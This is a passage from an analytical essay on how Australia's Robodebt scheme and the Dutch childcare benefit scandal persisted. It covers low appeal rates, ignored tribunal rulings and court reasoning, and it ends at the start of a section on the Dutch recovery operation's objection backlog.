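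The Royal Commission found that Australian legal aid commissions and community legal centres had played an important public role during Robodebt, and recommended that the government take this into account when it next reviewed their funding. The Australian Government's progress report, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists this recommendation as implemented. The evidence it gives is that the terms of reference for a funding review required an evaluation of the existing programme, which does not in itself provide more lawyers.

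### Were vulnerable people the least likely to appeal?

An appeal takes persistence as well as knowledge, because a person has to open the letter, find the papers, meet the deadline and keep going after the first refusal. The Dutch government's scientific advisory council had warned in its report *Weten is nog geen doen* ("Knowing is not yet doing") that the state expected too much self-reliance from citizens. Research described by the Dutch judiciary, the Rechtspraak (2023), found that the usual formal and mostly written procedures for objections and appeals did not suit the people who had to use them.

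Illness and distress made these tasks harder, and a repayment demand could itself cause distress. Schneider reports that some Robodebt recipients could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department put markers on the files of people it knew to be vulnerable, which should have kept them out of the scheme or brought them extra help, but it applied the markers inconsistently and they often expired. The Royal Commission recommended that markers never expire automatically and that staff talk to the person before removing one.

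Shame also kept people from appealing. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia avoid language that reinforces the stigma of receiving benefits. Someone who already feels judged for claiming support may find it easier to believe they made a mistake, or may not want to ask a former employer for payslips to show Centrelink.

This evidence makes it likely that vulnerable people appealed less often than others with the same debt, but it does not show how much less often. Most of it is testimony from people who eventually found a lawyer, an advocacy group or an inquiry, so the most isolated are probably missing. Comparing appeal rates between people with and without a vulnerability marker would be a better test. In the CAF 11 case, three quarters of the parents objected despite severe financial pressure, which suggests that good support can offset much of the effect of vulnerability.

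### What a low appeal rate says about accuracy

It is tempting to treat silence as agreement. If a demand for thousands of dollars is wrong, one would expect the person to complain, so an agency that hears few complaints may conclude that it makes few mistakes. The trouble is that the appeal rate depends on two unknowns. Ignoring appeals from people who really do owe the money, it is

appeal rate = share of demands that are wrong × share of people with a wrong demand who appeal.

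An agency cannot tell how many of its demands are wrong by counting appeals. If it sends out 100,000 demands, it will receive 3,000 appeals if 3 per cent of the demands are wrong and everyone affected appeals, but also if 60 per cent are wrong and only one in twenty of the people affected appeals.

Robodebt shows how wrong it can be to infer accuracy from a low number of appeals. All the debts calculated by income averaging were unlawful, yet few reached a tribunal because few people tried to appeal or managed to.

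In a 2018 letter, the Dutch tax authority explicitly took the fact that 55 CAF 11 parents had not objected to mean that none of them had been entitled to the benefit. It promised a written apology to all 166 parents who had objected, including those who had lost, but not to the 55. According to the letter, the 55 had received the benefit wrongly and had failed to report changes that would have reduced or ended it.

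The results for the parents who did object make this hard to believe. By May 2018, 142 of their cases were closed, and 115 of those parents (81 per cent) had got back all or part of their 2014 benefit. The office's own check in 2014 had restored only 14 of the 235 benefits. After objections, court cases and a reassessment, 134 parents had a full or partial right to the benefit, and 24 cases were still open.

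If the 55 parents who did not object had been right as often as those who did, about 45 of them would have been entitled to money. That estimate is probably too high, because a parent who knows a claim was false has little reason to object. But even if they were right only half as often, about 22 of them would have lost a benefit they should have had. The office's figure of zero is correct only if every parent with a valid claim objected, even though the letters at first left out the right to object and never explained what was wrong.

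The assumption also affected whose cases were reviewed. In March 2017, the Council of State condemned the way the office had stopped the benefits, and the office agreed to reassess the objections it had rejected. But Van den Berg and colleagues report that it would not, on its own initiative, reopen the files of parents who had never objected.

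## Why did hundreds of tribunal rulings fail to stop Robodebt?

People who took a Robodebt debt as far as the AAT usually won. From 2016, its members questioned income averaging in more than 400 decisions. The department accepted these decisions for the people concerned but kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019.

### What the tribunal decided, and how often

Bill Shorten, then Minister for Government Services, told parliament in 2023 that the tribunal had found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt in 424 cases (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Kyrou, citing the Royal Commission's report, gives 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal member doubted that the debt was accurate because the department had used averaging to calculate it.

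Only some members went further and held that such debts were unlawful. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts about 210 rulings against the scheme's legality. Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney, made several of these rulings himself. The Royal Commission's count of 431 decisions also runs two years past the end of the scheme, so some of them came too late to serve as a warning.

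Members accepted averaging in about 114 other decisions, so it failed in roughly four out of five of the cases that dealt with it. The Canberra Times reports the commission's finding that the 114 decisions, unlike Carney's, did not consider the legal provisions and principles that might make averaging unlawful. According to Shorten, the government's lawyers did not argue in any of these 500 or more cases that the law allowed averaging.

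The two groups total 545 decisions, or about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. That is far below the 15 per cent ceiling implied by the tribunal's whole caseload. Carney compares reviews with the number of original decisions, and estimates that only one in 2,000 of those decisions reached the tribunal.

### Carney's five rulings

Carney had been a tribunal member for almost 40 years when he heard his first Robodebt case. He used a legal power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside on 8 March 2017 and ruled against Robodebt in four more cases that year.

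Carney later published the legal argument in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018). It starts from the rule that a welfare debt exists only if a provision of the Social Security Act creates it. No provision creates a debt merely because tax records and benefit records differ, so Centrelink has to show that it paid the person more than they were entitled to.

The Act sets entitlement fortnight by fortnight, so an averaged income cannot show what a person was entitled to in a given fortnight. Carney compared averaging to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26.

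Carney then relied on a 1984 Federal Court case, *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, for the rule that the agency must produce evidence of an overpayment. An older High Court principle adds that inexact proof and indirect inference are not enough to support a serious allegation, and he considered an alleged debt serious enough for this principle to apply. If the agency cannot produce the evidence, no debt exists in law.

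This argument applied equally to everyone whose debt rested on averaged income alone, so the ruling could have corrected the error in all their cases. In March 2017 it could still have prevented most of the harm, because most of the scheme's reviews were yet to come.

Carney learned by email in September 2017 that the government would not renew his appointment. Crikey reported that Andrea Treble, another member who had found flaws in Centrelink's calculations that March, had also left by September. It presented both departures as punishment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that the government had removed people to prevent scrutiny of the scheme. Carney told The Canberra Times he was "actually pleased", because leaving the tribunal had let him criticise the scheme publicly several months sooner.

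### What the department did with the rulings

The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's first decision. They came to the same conclusion about other first-tier losses, and the department did not take any of them to the second tier. It also did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. Australian government agencies must act as "model litigants", which means dealing fairly with weaker opponents, and the commission found that this duty required the department to disclose the ruling. Because the department did not disclose it, the next tribunal member to hear a Robodebt case might have to work out the same legal problem from the beginning.

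The lawyers' stated reason for not appealing was that the rulings contained no error of law. This is a poor explanation, since the department did not need an error of law to go to the second tier, where another member would have looked at the whole case afresh. It also doesn't explain why the department was still using averaging to prove debts if the lawyers could find no legal mistake in a ruling that averaging did not prove a debt. The commission's explanation, as Kyrou summarises it, is that the department felt free to reject the reasoning because not every member of the tribunal had adopted it.

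A recommendation from May 2018 gave a different reason for not appealing: a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. The tribunal usually published second-tier decisions but not first-tier ones, so an appeal by the department would have brought averaging to public attention. By accepting a loss at the first tier, the department gave up one debt and avoided a published ruling.

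Secrecy also made other people less likely to appeal. Carney argued in 2018 that recipients would have been more willing to question their debts if they had known the tribunal was overturning similar ones.

Officials below the department's top ranks knew about the losses. The exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme includes an email with the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now there's a fourth!)". OCI, or Online Compliance Intervention, was the department's name for Robodebt, and AAT1 was the tribunal's first tier. In another email, reported by the Goulburn Post, a colleague of Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of internal reviews, warned that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box".

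When staff asked whether to write off a debt after a ruling against averaging, a department lawyer, Brian Sparkes, replied that "it is not the case we cannot raise a debt", provided they had tried other ways to find out the person's income. InDaily reported this evidence in January 2023. The condition did not restrict staff much. Bundy told the commission that the department regarded averaging as a last resort and used it after two failed attempts to contact a recipient, although it could still have asked the employer.

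### Why one ruling did not bind the department in other cases

When an AAT member replaced an official's decision, the new decision applied only to the person who had appealed. It did not bind other members, as a higher court's ruling would, or order the agency to change how it treated anyone else.

The law did create a weaker link between cases by requiring the department's secretary to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions when running the social security system. But the commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the rulings against averaging, so this requirement had no effect.

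Carney uses an American term, *administrative non-acquiescence*, for an agency's practice of obeying a ruling in one case but keeping the policy that the ruling rejected. An agency can defend the practice when tribunal members disagree and it wants a higher body to settle the question, but then it should appeal. The Federal Court likewise said, when it approved the class action settlement in 2021, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed with them, by appealing to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the passage.

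The Administrative Review Council, a body outside the department, might have noticed the pattern. It monitored the whole system of administrative decisions and appeals, and its members included the Ombudsman. The government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a functioning council would probably have publicly recommended ending Robodebt once the tribunal began ruling against it.

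### Could anyone have read 13,000 decisions a year?

Bundy admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the 2017 tribunal ruling that Robodebt debts were not legally enforceable. According to The New Daily, she defended this by saying that 400 staff could not read all of the tribunal's roughly 13,000 decisions a year.

Her arithmetic is less convincing than it sounds. Split among 400 people, 13,000 decisions a year is about 33 each, or fewer than one a week. Reading them all would still have been a poor use of her staff's time, since they also had internal reviews to do, but they only needed to read the ones that dealt with averaging. There were 545 of those, or about 78 a year, which one person could have read in full.

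That person would first have had to know which decisions to read. The department had solved this problem at least in part, because its lawyers were examining first-tier losses and advising on whether to appeal. They had considered Carney's ruling. But the department had no reliable way to get an important ruling from the lawyers to someone with the authority to stop the scheme. The commission recommended that Services Australia set up a system to identify first-tier cases with significant legal or policy issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials.

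Bundy had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging either. According to The New Daily, she said that "it was an extremely busy time" and that she had assumed "these things had been resolved". A heavy workload may explain why she missed the advice, but it does not explain the May 2018 recommendation, whose author understood what an appeal would reveal.

### Warnings from lawyers

The department's own lawyers had also made the legal argument against averaging. On 10 January 2017, two months before Carney's first ruling, one of them told a senior colleague by email that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's main legal adviser. In the email, which InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported, he noted that officials were considering the issue "at the highest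 levels".

The department began to ask for that advice and then stopped. In the speech *Justice for Robodebt*, Greggery (2023), the commission's senior counsel, says the commission concluded that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had directed officers to end the process.

In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks explained at a national conference of administrative lawyers why the legislation did not permit the calculation. Lawyers from both departments were in the audience. Annette Musolino, the most senior lawyer at Human Services, dismissed his points in her advice to Campbell.

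Carney's academic writing had more effect than his rulings, but it did not stop the scheme either. A journal article he published in 2018, together with another tribunal decision against averaging, prompted the Department of Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In draft advice in August 2018, the firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. Greggery says the commission found evidence that officials made a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft.

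### What the Ombudsman missed

Unlike the tribunal, the Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme and publish his conclusions. But in his April 2017 report, published a month after Carney's first ruling, he did not tell the public that averaging was unlawful.

Part of the reason is that officials misled the Ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson did so intentionally, and it quotes the Royal Commission's account of what happened. Wilson did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting on 16 January 2017. The Ombudsman's office later received that advice together with new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The lawyer who wrote the new advice had approved the earlier advice, and the Royal Commission concluded that she changed her position under pressure from a more senior official.

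An explanation sent with the documents falsely stated that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and that Human Services had since changed how it planned to use averaging. The original instructions to the lawyer would have shown that the proposal was the same, but the Ombudsman did not get them. (The Royal Commission's findings about Wilson came from a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026 after the investigations it recommended had ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).)

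Deception only partly explains this, because two contradictory legal opinions from the same lawyer should have prompted more questions. Carney wrote in 2018 that the Ombudsman either had not asked "the law question" or had not pressed it, and called this an unforgivable mistake in an otherwise impressive report. His 2026 article cites the commission's finding that a culture of "keeping in with government" had led the office to leave strong powers unused and keep its doubts about legality out of its reports. The office also showed its draft to the departments, as fairness required. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported evidence that Human Services had been able to "effectively co-write" the final version.

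The Ombudsman's report then made the scheme harder to challenge. Craig Storen, a former general manager at Human Services, confirmed to the commission that the department's standard reply to bad publicity was that the Ombudsman had not found Robodebt unlawful. Greggery says the outcome crushed people who had hoped the investigation would vindicate them.

### From Masterton to Amato

A Federal Court judgment on the legality of averaging would have been much harder to confine to one person's case. But it was difficult to get a case that far because the tribunal worked fairly well for individuals. Lawyers looking for a test case generally needed someone who had exhausted the other appeals and still had a debt, and most people who challenged averaging at the tribunal won. Some cases reached the second tier without an appeal by the department, but none went on to the Federal Court.

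Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case directly to that court in early 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse who had been a university student. She asked for a declaration, the court's formal statement of the legal position, to settle whether the scheme was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid argued that an income figure for a financial year was irrelevant to a debt that depended on fortnightly entitlements.

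In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor advised the department that Masterton had a "very good" chance of winning. After she filed her evidence, the department accepted that it had counted some of her income twice and recalculated her debt as about A$700. It then reduced the debt to zero.

The waiver could have ended the case without a judgment, because a judge may refuse to make a declaration that would have no practical effect for the parties. Once Masterton owed nothing, the government could argue that a ruling on her debt would not help her, even though it would have helped several hundred thousand others. By waiving about A$700, the government had a chance of avoiding a ruling that endangered demands worth more than A$1.7 billion. If the tactic worked, the government could repeat it with the next applicant, who would also have to find a lawyer and be willing to sue.

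The argument over whether Masterton's declaration still had a purpose was not resolved. Within weeks of it, Victoria Legal Aid filed a similar case for a second client, Deanna Amato, and Masterton's case waited while Amato's went ahead. Greggery says the facts of Amato's case did not allow the department to recalculate her debt to zero, so the same objection did not arise. The department had also taken her tax refund, which her case challenged too.

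The government now asked the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, whether the scheme was lawful. The Solicitor-General confirmed in September 2019 that it was not. In November the government announced that it would stop relying solely on averaging, and about a week later, shortly before the hearing, it conceded Amato's case.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the orders of 27 November 2019 in *Amato v Commonwealth* declared that Amato's debt was "not validly made", that the seizure of her tax refund was invalid and that there was no basis for the 10 per cent fee. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so the government did not have to defend averaging at a contested hearing. The orders formally settled only Amato's debt. The wider effect came from the government's decision to stop averaging and, in 2020, to cancel the other debts.

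The two court cases achieved this in less than a year, after more than three years of tribunal rulings had failed to. The legal argument was largely the one Carney had accepted in March 2017. But now a court was about to rule on it in public, and the department could no longer avoid the ruling by dropping a single debt.

### Did the department drop individual cases to protect the scheme?

Carney wrote in 2026 that the department's failure to appeal was "palpably by design", because a second-tier ruling might have forced it to apply the result to everyone. Shorten told parliament that people who reached the tribunal got "hush money". The phrase is misleading for most of these cases, because the department lost and complied with the decision; it did not pay applicants to withdraw.

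The May 2018 recommendation is the best evidence for Carney's view, since it explicitly weighed the danger of publicity. The Masterton case also supports his view. The department knew it would probably lose, reduced the debt to nothing and kept the scheme going for another eight months. When Storen testified that the department had still considered averaging valid, Commissioner Catherine Holmes asked why it had not defended the method in the Federal Court. He replied that he had understood the legal advice to concern only Masterton, but eventually accepted that the advice clearly implied the wider scheme was unlawful. At another hearing, Holmes described the official response to legal doubts as "hunker down and wait to be sued" (InDaily, *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink*, 2023).

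Some evidence also counts against a single plan. The department had a genuine reason to recalculate Masterton's debt, because it had counted the same income twice. Its lawyers recorded a legal reason for not appealing, though a bad one, and officials could tell themselves that the question was open because 114 decisions had favoured averaging. The secretary did not know about the adverse rulings, so she could hardly have ordered staff to hide them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell and Musolino of corrupt conduct, but it investigated specific events, not the department's overall handling of tribunal cases.

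By May 2018, at least one adviser had recommended avoiding an appeal in order to protect the scheme, and the department's conduct in 2019 is hard to explain without a similar motive. The evidence is weaker for the earlier cases, because an official who only wanted to close a file would also have accepted the loss and corrected that one person's debt. Debt letters would have kept going out even if nobody had approved a cover-up.

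## Why did Dutch judges uphold the demands until 2019?

Robodebt's legal error lasted because the department ignored the tribunal members who had found it. The Dutch error lasted because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, approved it. The court accepted the all-or-nothing rule in 2011 and applied it until October 2019. During that time, parents sometimes won on other points, but never on the rule itself.

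Dutch judges deliberate in secret, so most of what outsiders know about the court's reasoning comes from a self-examination it published in November 2021. The Council of State's main report, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases"; Raad van State, 2021), records 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020. The court ruled on 1,591 of them, and in about 1,000 of those cases the office had set the benefit to zero.

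### From no proof to partial proof

In the first cases, in 2011, parents could prove little or nothing of what they had spent on childcare. One family could account for about €1,600 of some €60,000 in costs over two years. The court reasoned that the benefit depended on the cost of care and recipients had to give the office the information it needed, so parents had to be able to show that they had incurred costs and how high they were. Proportionality was hardly an issue, because a parent who could show no costs had no claim to the benefit.

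On 19 December 2012 the court extended this to a father who could prove that he had paid €7,276 of the €9,275 he owed his childminder. He argued that he was entitled to benefit for at least the part he had paid. According to Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), a review of the case law by a working group at the court, the judges did not address this argument. They cited the 2011 rulings, although those concerned people with almost no proof, and approved a benefit of zero. The law professor S.E. Zijlstra later warned against judgments of this kind, in which each ruling refers to an earlier one and none contains the full argument.

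A district court gave a fuller explanation in a case from November 2013, and the Council upheld its judgment. The court reasoned that a "cost" is spending that leaves a person poorer. Parents who had passed on the benefit but had not paid all of their own share on time had not shown that they were poorer, so they had no costs. The working group noticed that this reasoning was wrong because the parent did become poorer once the office demanded the whole advance back, by far more than the unpaid share. The judges had given more weight to the parent's duty to pay that share.

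### The ruling of 2 April 2014

The court heard several similar cases on one day in November 2013 and used one of them to set out its position in full. In that case, a mother had agreed to pay €7,759.20 for the care of her two children in 2009. She paid part of it only in November 2011, saying she had been short of money. She asked for a proportionally lower benefit instead of none.

Before the judgment, a group of judges and court lawyers discussed whether the benefits office could pay benefit on the part of the bill that a parent had paid. One argument in favour was that a person who claims too large an income tax deduction does not lose the whole refund. One argument against was that agencies that give subsidies often refuse the whole sum when the recipient breaks a condition. The office also argued that if parents who overstated their costs lost only the excess, they would have no reason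 to report honestly, since the worst that could happen was that they received the correct amount.

That worry is a poor reason to take a year's benefit from someone who paid late because she had no money. It is reasonable when people lie, although the office could also fine them.

The court decided for the office, with a new legal argument:

1. The benefit depends on the hours and the price that the parent and the childminder have agreed.
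2. The childcare act requires them to record this in a written contract.
3. If the parent has paid less than the contract says, the care did not take place on the basis of that contract.
4. Care without such a contract gives no right to benefit.

In the third step, the court treated parents who had not paid the full bill as having no contract. L.J.A. Damen, another legal scholar, objected that the court never explained why a partly paid contract should not count. The step also ruled out a proportional reduction, since a parent without a contract was entitled to nothing.

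In this case and the earlier ones, the shortfall was in the parent's own share. But the new argument applied equally to a shortfall of any size. The office began to cite the ruling against parents who had paid most of their share, and the court agreed in those cases too.

### What happened to the judges who disagreed

The district court in Rotterdam had instead awarded benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. It explained why in a letter to the Council. Judges from the district courts and the Council discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, two months before the ruling. The Council never answered the letter or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in its judgments. It now calls this a missed opportunity.

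The benefits office appealed against the Rotterdam judgments. Between July 2014 and March 2017 the Council decided 19 of these appeals in the office's favour, and the Rotterdam court then gave up its own approach. In October 2023 a parliamentary inquiry questioned Cooijmans, a judge who had handled such cases in Rotterdam from 2012 to 2016. The hearing opened with a promise to respect the secrecy of judges' deliberations (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Some people at the Council had doubts as well, but parents and their lawyers could not know about them because Dutch judges do not publish dissenting opinions.

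Most other district courts followed the Council. The district courts reported in their own study of these cases that judges generally found the answer obvious from 2010 to 2013, because parents had often failed to meet several requirements at once. Some courts also saw strong signs that childminding agencies and parents were deliberately abusing the system. Many appeals never reached a decision on the rule. The courts dismissed a large number because parents had missed a formal requirement, such as paying the court fee on time, and appellants withdrew more than a quarter of the cases, according to the figures that alarmed Schuurmans.

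### 8 June 2016: a shortfall of €296

The Council reconsidered the rule in 2016, in the case of a parent who could not prove payment of €296 out of €9,589. The parent relied on the General Administrative Law Act, which forbids decisions whose harmful effects are disproportionate to their purpose.

Under the same act, an agency weighs the interests involved only as far as other legislation allows. The court held that two laws left no room for this. In its view, the childcare act fixed the costs at the agreed hours times the agreed price, and Article 26 of the law on income-related benefits made the parent liable for the full amount to be recovered. The court therefore did not consider whether taking back a year's benefit over €296 was proportionate.

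But the court had filled the gap in the childcare act with its own interpretation in earlier rulings, and now treated that interpretation as something parliament had required. Raad van State describes the court as having swum into a fish trap of its own making.

The parent also argued that €296, only 3.09 per cent of the total cost, should count as one of the "rounding differences" that the office ignored. The court instead compared the €296 with the parent's own share of the cost. It was 23.21 per cent of that share, which the court found too much to ignore.

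In other disputes about childcare benefit, the same court interpreted the law more freely. One week earlier it had ruled that the office could not reduce a benefit more than five years after the end of the benefit year, although the law contained no time limit. In February 2017 it rejected the office's view that a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a single late monthly payment, because such a loss would be disproportionate. That November it decided that gaps in a contract did not matter if other papers showed the hours, the rate and full payment. The judges evidently could read limits into these laws when they wanted to, which makes it harder to accept that the wording alone stopped them in June 2016.

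The March 2017 ruling in favour of the CAF 11 parents also made an exception to the rule. The court assessed the months before the office stopped their payments separately from the months after, so that the parents did not lose the benefit for the earlier months over bills they could no longer pay.

From 2015 onwards, judges often encouraged the two sides to settle at the hearing, especially when the papers suggested that the parent had paid after all. About 100 cases ended this way. The Council kept no record of the settlements, and the district courts did not hear about them. Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming* (2021), a second working group's report on how the judges reached their decisions, includes interviews with lawyers, some of whom suspected that the court used settlements to avoid writing a ruling that broke with the rule. The Council accepts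 that settlements probably kept it from a more structural solution. The Australian department's decision not to appeal when it lost had a similar effect, because there too one person got help and nobody else learned why.

### What the judges could not see

A family's case reached the courts in pieces. For each year of benefit, the office made separate decisions on the advance, the final benefit, the repayment and the payment plan. A parent had to challenge each decision separately, and the judge saw only the one under appeal. Disputes about forced collection went to the civil courts. A judge deciding whether a mother had a right to benefit for 2009 might therefore know nothing about the demands for other years or the bailiff collecting the debt. Judges at most district courts said they had not seen what happened to parents in the end. For example, they did not know that the office often failed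 to leave people the minimum income that the law protects from creditors.

When judges at the Council asked about the consequences, the office's representatives said that parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could pay what they could afford for 24 months, and that the office would not collect the rest. But the office left certain debts out of its calculation of what people could afford, so some parents on a payment plan still faced forced collection.

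The evidence before the court could also be incomplete. Lawyers found that documents their clients had sent to the office were missing from the court file, and other investigations established that the tax authority had withheld documents. Raad van State says that this did not emerge in the appeals it heard, but a court would struggle to notice that a document it had never received was missing. Three parents believed that the court had accepted late documents from the office without showing them to the parents, but the files indicated that the court had shared them with everyone.

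Parents had little time to fill the gaps in person. The court normally scheduled 30 minutes for a hearing before a single judge and gave each side five minutes to present its case. Even the tax authority's representatives thought this could be too strict for parents who had been fighting for years.

Still, parents and their lawyers told the judges how large the demands were, and over the years the court dealt with about 1,000 cases in which the office had set a benefit to zero. Sixty-one judges took part in the childcare benefit cases, so each may have seen only a few, but a special group at the court met repeatedly to discuss them. Some members later said their colleagues had emphasised uniform treatment so much that it was difficult to say an outcome felt wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised the office in a 2017 report, but the court probably did not feel that the report applied to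 it, because it had already ruled in favour of the CAF 11 parents.

Workload does not seem to have been an important reason. The Council does not list it among the factors that explain why it changed course so late, and childcare benefit made up just over 1 per cent of the roughly 160,000 cases it received between 2008 and 2020. Short hearings may have hidden some of the harm, but many judges and lawyers discussed the rule at length in 2014 and again in 2016, and kept it both times.

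### The reversal of October 2019

The court received little criticism from legal scholars before 2019. Its legal working group found only two authors who had written about the rule. In 2018 the tax adviser H.A. Elbert described a parent who receives €18,000 for a bill of €17,999 and has to repay all of it. In April 2019 the law professor Michiel Scheltema gave a lecture with several of the Council's judges in the audience. Using a simplified version of the €296 case, he pointed out that the children had gone to childcare and the benefit had paid for it, so the benefit had fully achieved its purpose. The Council says that his lecture and the article based on it encouraged it to abandon the rule.

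The court changed its position in two rulings on 23 October 2019. In one case, a mother could not prove that she had paid €2,174.30 of her €15,769 in childcare costs for 2014, or about half her bill for 2015. The court decided that the childcare act allowed the benefits office to grant benefit for the costs a parent had paid. Since the office had a choice, it also had to make sure the result was proportionate.

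In the other case, the office demanded €34,566 for 2010 from a mother of five. The money had gone straight to a childminding agency, hardly any childcare had taken place, and a criminal court had convicted two people over false benefit applications that included hers. The court deciding her case reinterpreted Article 26 to mean that parents had to repay, but the office could demand less than the full amount. It found that demanding all of it from a victim of crime was disproportionate.

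The court reached both results by reinterpreting provisions that it had considered binding three years earlier. It gave the office 26 weeks to take new decisions in the two cases and let the office decide what to do about all the parents it had already turned down. New disputes soon became rare. The Council had received 209 childcare benefit cases in 2012. In 2020 it closed nine, six of them because the appellant or the office withdrew.

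### Did the law leave the judges a choice?

Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the president of the Council's judicial division, defended the old case law in a 2021 article. He conceded that the childcare act would have allowed a milder approach, but argued that Article 26 did not, because it made the parent liable for the recovery "in its entirety". He believed parliament had wanted "no mercy". Parliament had also rejected a hardship clause, although the Council's advisory division had recommended one.

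The political climate was also harsh. In 2013 the press revealed that gangs had collected Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands. Members of parliament demanded stricter enforcement, and in 2014 a majority voted down a request to investigate how severe the recoveries were and soften them somewhat. People at the court acknowledged that this debate had influenced them. Two critics, J. and R.H. van de Beeten, replied that parliament had written Article 26 years before the fraud and had not changed it since, so the outcry could not show what the article meant.

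The wording of Article 26 is also less clear than Van Ettekoven suggested. Leonard Besselink, a professor of constitutional law, pointed out that owing "the amount of the recovery" in full is different from owing the whole advance. The article does not set the size of the recovery. The office could have complied with the law by making a parent with €400 of missing receipts repay the €360 overpayment in full. Besselink concluded that the court's old case law had contradicted the statute. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, considered Article 26 strict but found nothing in the childcare act that required a benefit of zero. He accused the court of deliberately making itself powerless. Zijlstra proposed more generally that judges should not adopt a reading that hurts citizens unless the text or history of the law clearly requires it.

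Others defended the court. Van den Brink and Ortlep thought its choice understandable and lawful, and mainly blamed parliament for not specifying when a benefit should fall to zero. R. Jue doubted that a hardship clause would have helped, because Dutch courts rarely let people benefit from one.

Commentators also disagree about what a judge may do if a statute really is that harsh. Under a Supreme Court precedent, Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against general legal principles such as proportionality. Scheltema argued that proportionality should prevail anyway. Several authors cited other decisions in which judges had declined to apply a statute in an exceptional case. J.C.A. de Poorter thought the Council had no such power, and called its new reading of Article 26 an emergency measure.

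For parents who had paid part of their bill, the critics have the better argument. The court could have granted them benefit for the costs they had proven, which Van Ettekoven accepts the childcare act allowed, and then applied Article 26 to the rest of the advance. This would not have overridden any statute. His defence is stronger in the case of the mother of five. She had received almost no childcare, so nearly all of her advance was an overpayment and Article 26 was a real obstacle. Most authors Raad van State surveyed criticised the court's reading of that article, but they disagreed about what it should have done instead.

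### The apology, and the verdict of parliament

Van Ettekoven also led the group that carried out the Council's self-examination. Its main conclusion, ten months after the cabinet resigned, was that the court could and should have changed the rule sooner. Parents had not received the legal protection they were entitled to expect, and the Council apologised to them. The Council still considers a benefit of zero appropriate for people who could not account for any of the money.

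The parliamentary committee of 2020 had been harsher. It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. It argued that the Council should have used general legal principles to set the strict law aside. A former judge, P.J.G. Kapteyn, called this criticism opportunistic, since parliament had knowingly adopted the law and could have changed it at any time. The 2024 inquiry again held all three branches responsible.

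The Council's rulings had a much wider effect than those of the Australian tribunal members. After April 2014 the benefits office cited the Council's judgment in its decisions, most district courts followed it, and the Council overturned the Rotterdam judgments that did not. If the Council had agreed with Rotterdam that spring, the benefits office and the other courts could have followed that ruling instead, ending the all-or-nothing rule five and a half years earlier.

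## Why did repairing the damage create a second backlog?

By the end of 2025 the Dutch state had spent about €6.9 billion on its recovery operation (*hersteloperatie*) for the parents. Objections to its decisions were still open in 8,703 cases, according to the government's written answers to MPs, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Parents were again waiting for overdue decisions and missing files. *Herstel in uitvoering*, a book review in the Dutch law journal NJB, says that the measures to repair the injustice failed just as the benefits system had.

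### One queue after another

Parents could apply until the end of 2023. A special agency within the benefits office, the UHT, first gave each application a quick test, and parents who passed received €30,000. A case handler then made a full assessment by going through the computer records for each year, asking for the parent's own account and calculating the compensation. A recognised parent could not get less than €30,000. Anyone who disagreed with the result could object, and parents with larger losses, such as a job or a house, could claim further damages.

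The state secretary in charge, Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, reported 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025.

| Queue | Received | Finished by end of 2025 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | 69,577 | 69,218 | about 360 |
| Objection | 19,903 | 11,200 | 8,703 |
| Further damages | about 19,000 (by March 2026) | 3,348 | over 15,000 |

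For years the longest wait was for the full assessment. At the end of 2022, 59,417 parents had applied and the agency had completed only 20,435 assessments. It grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, and had almost cleared this queue by the end of 2025.

But parents could challenge every completed assessment. Of the parents who got their result between mid-2023 and mid-2024, 24 per cent objected. The share fell to 17 per cent the following year, but by then the agency was completing more assessments. In total, 13,987 of the 19,903 objections were against full assessments. The others concerned matters such as the quick test, damages and late applications.

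The agency closed 5,597 objections in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. It also received 5,713 new ones, so the backlog grew slightly, from 8,587 to 8,703. Meanwhile it cut its staff by a third, to 1,562, because the assessments were nearly finished.

### Why an objection took so long

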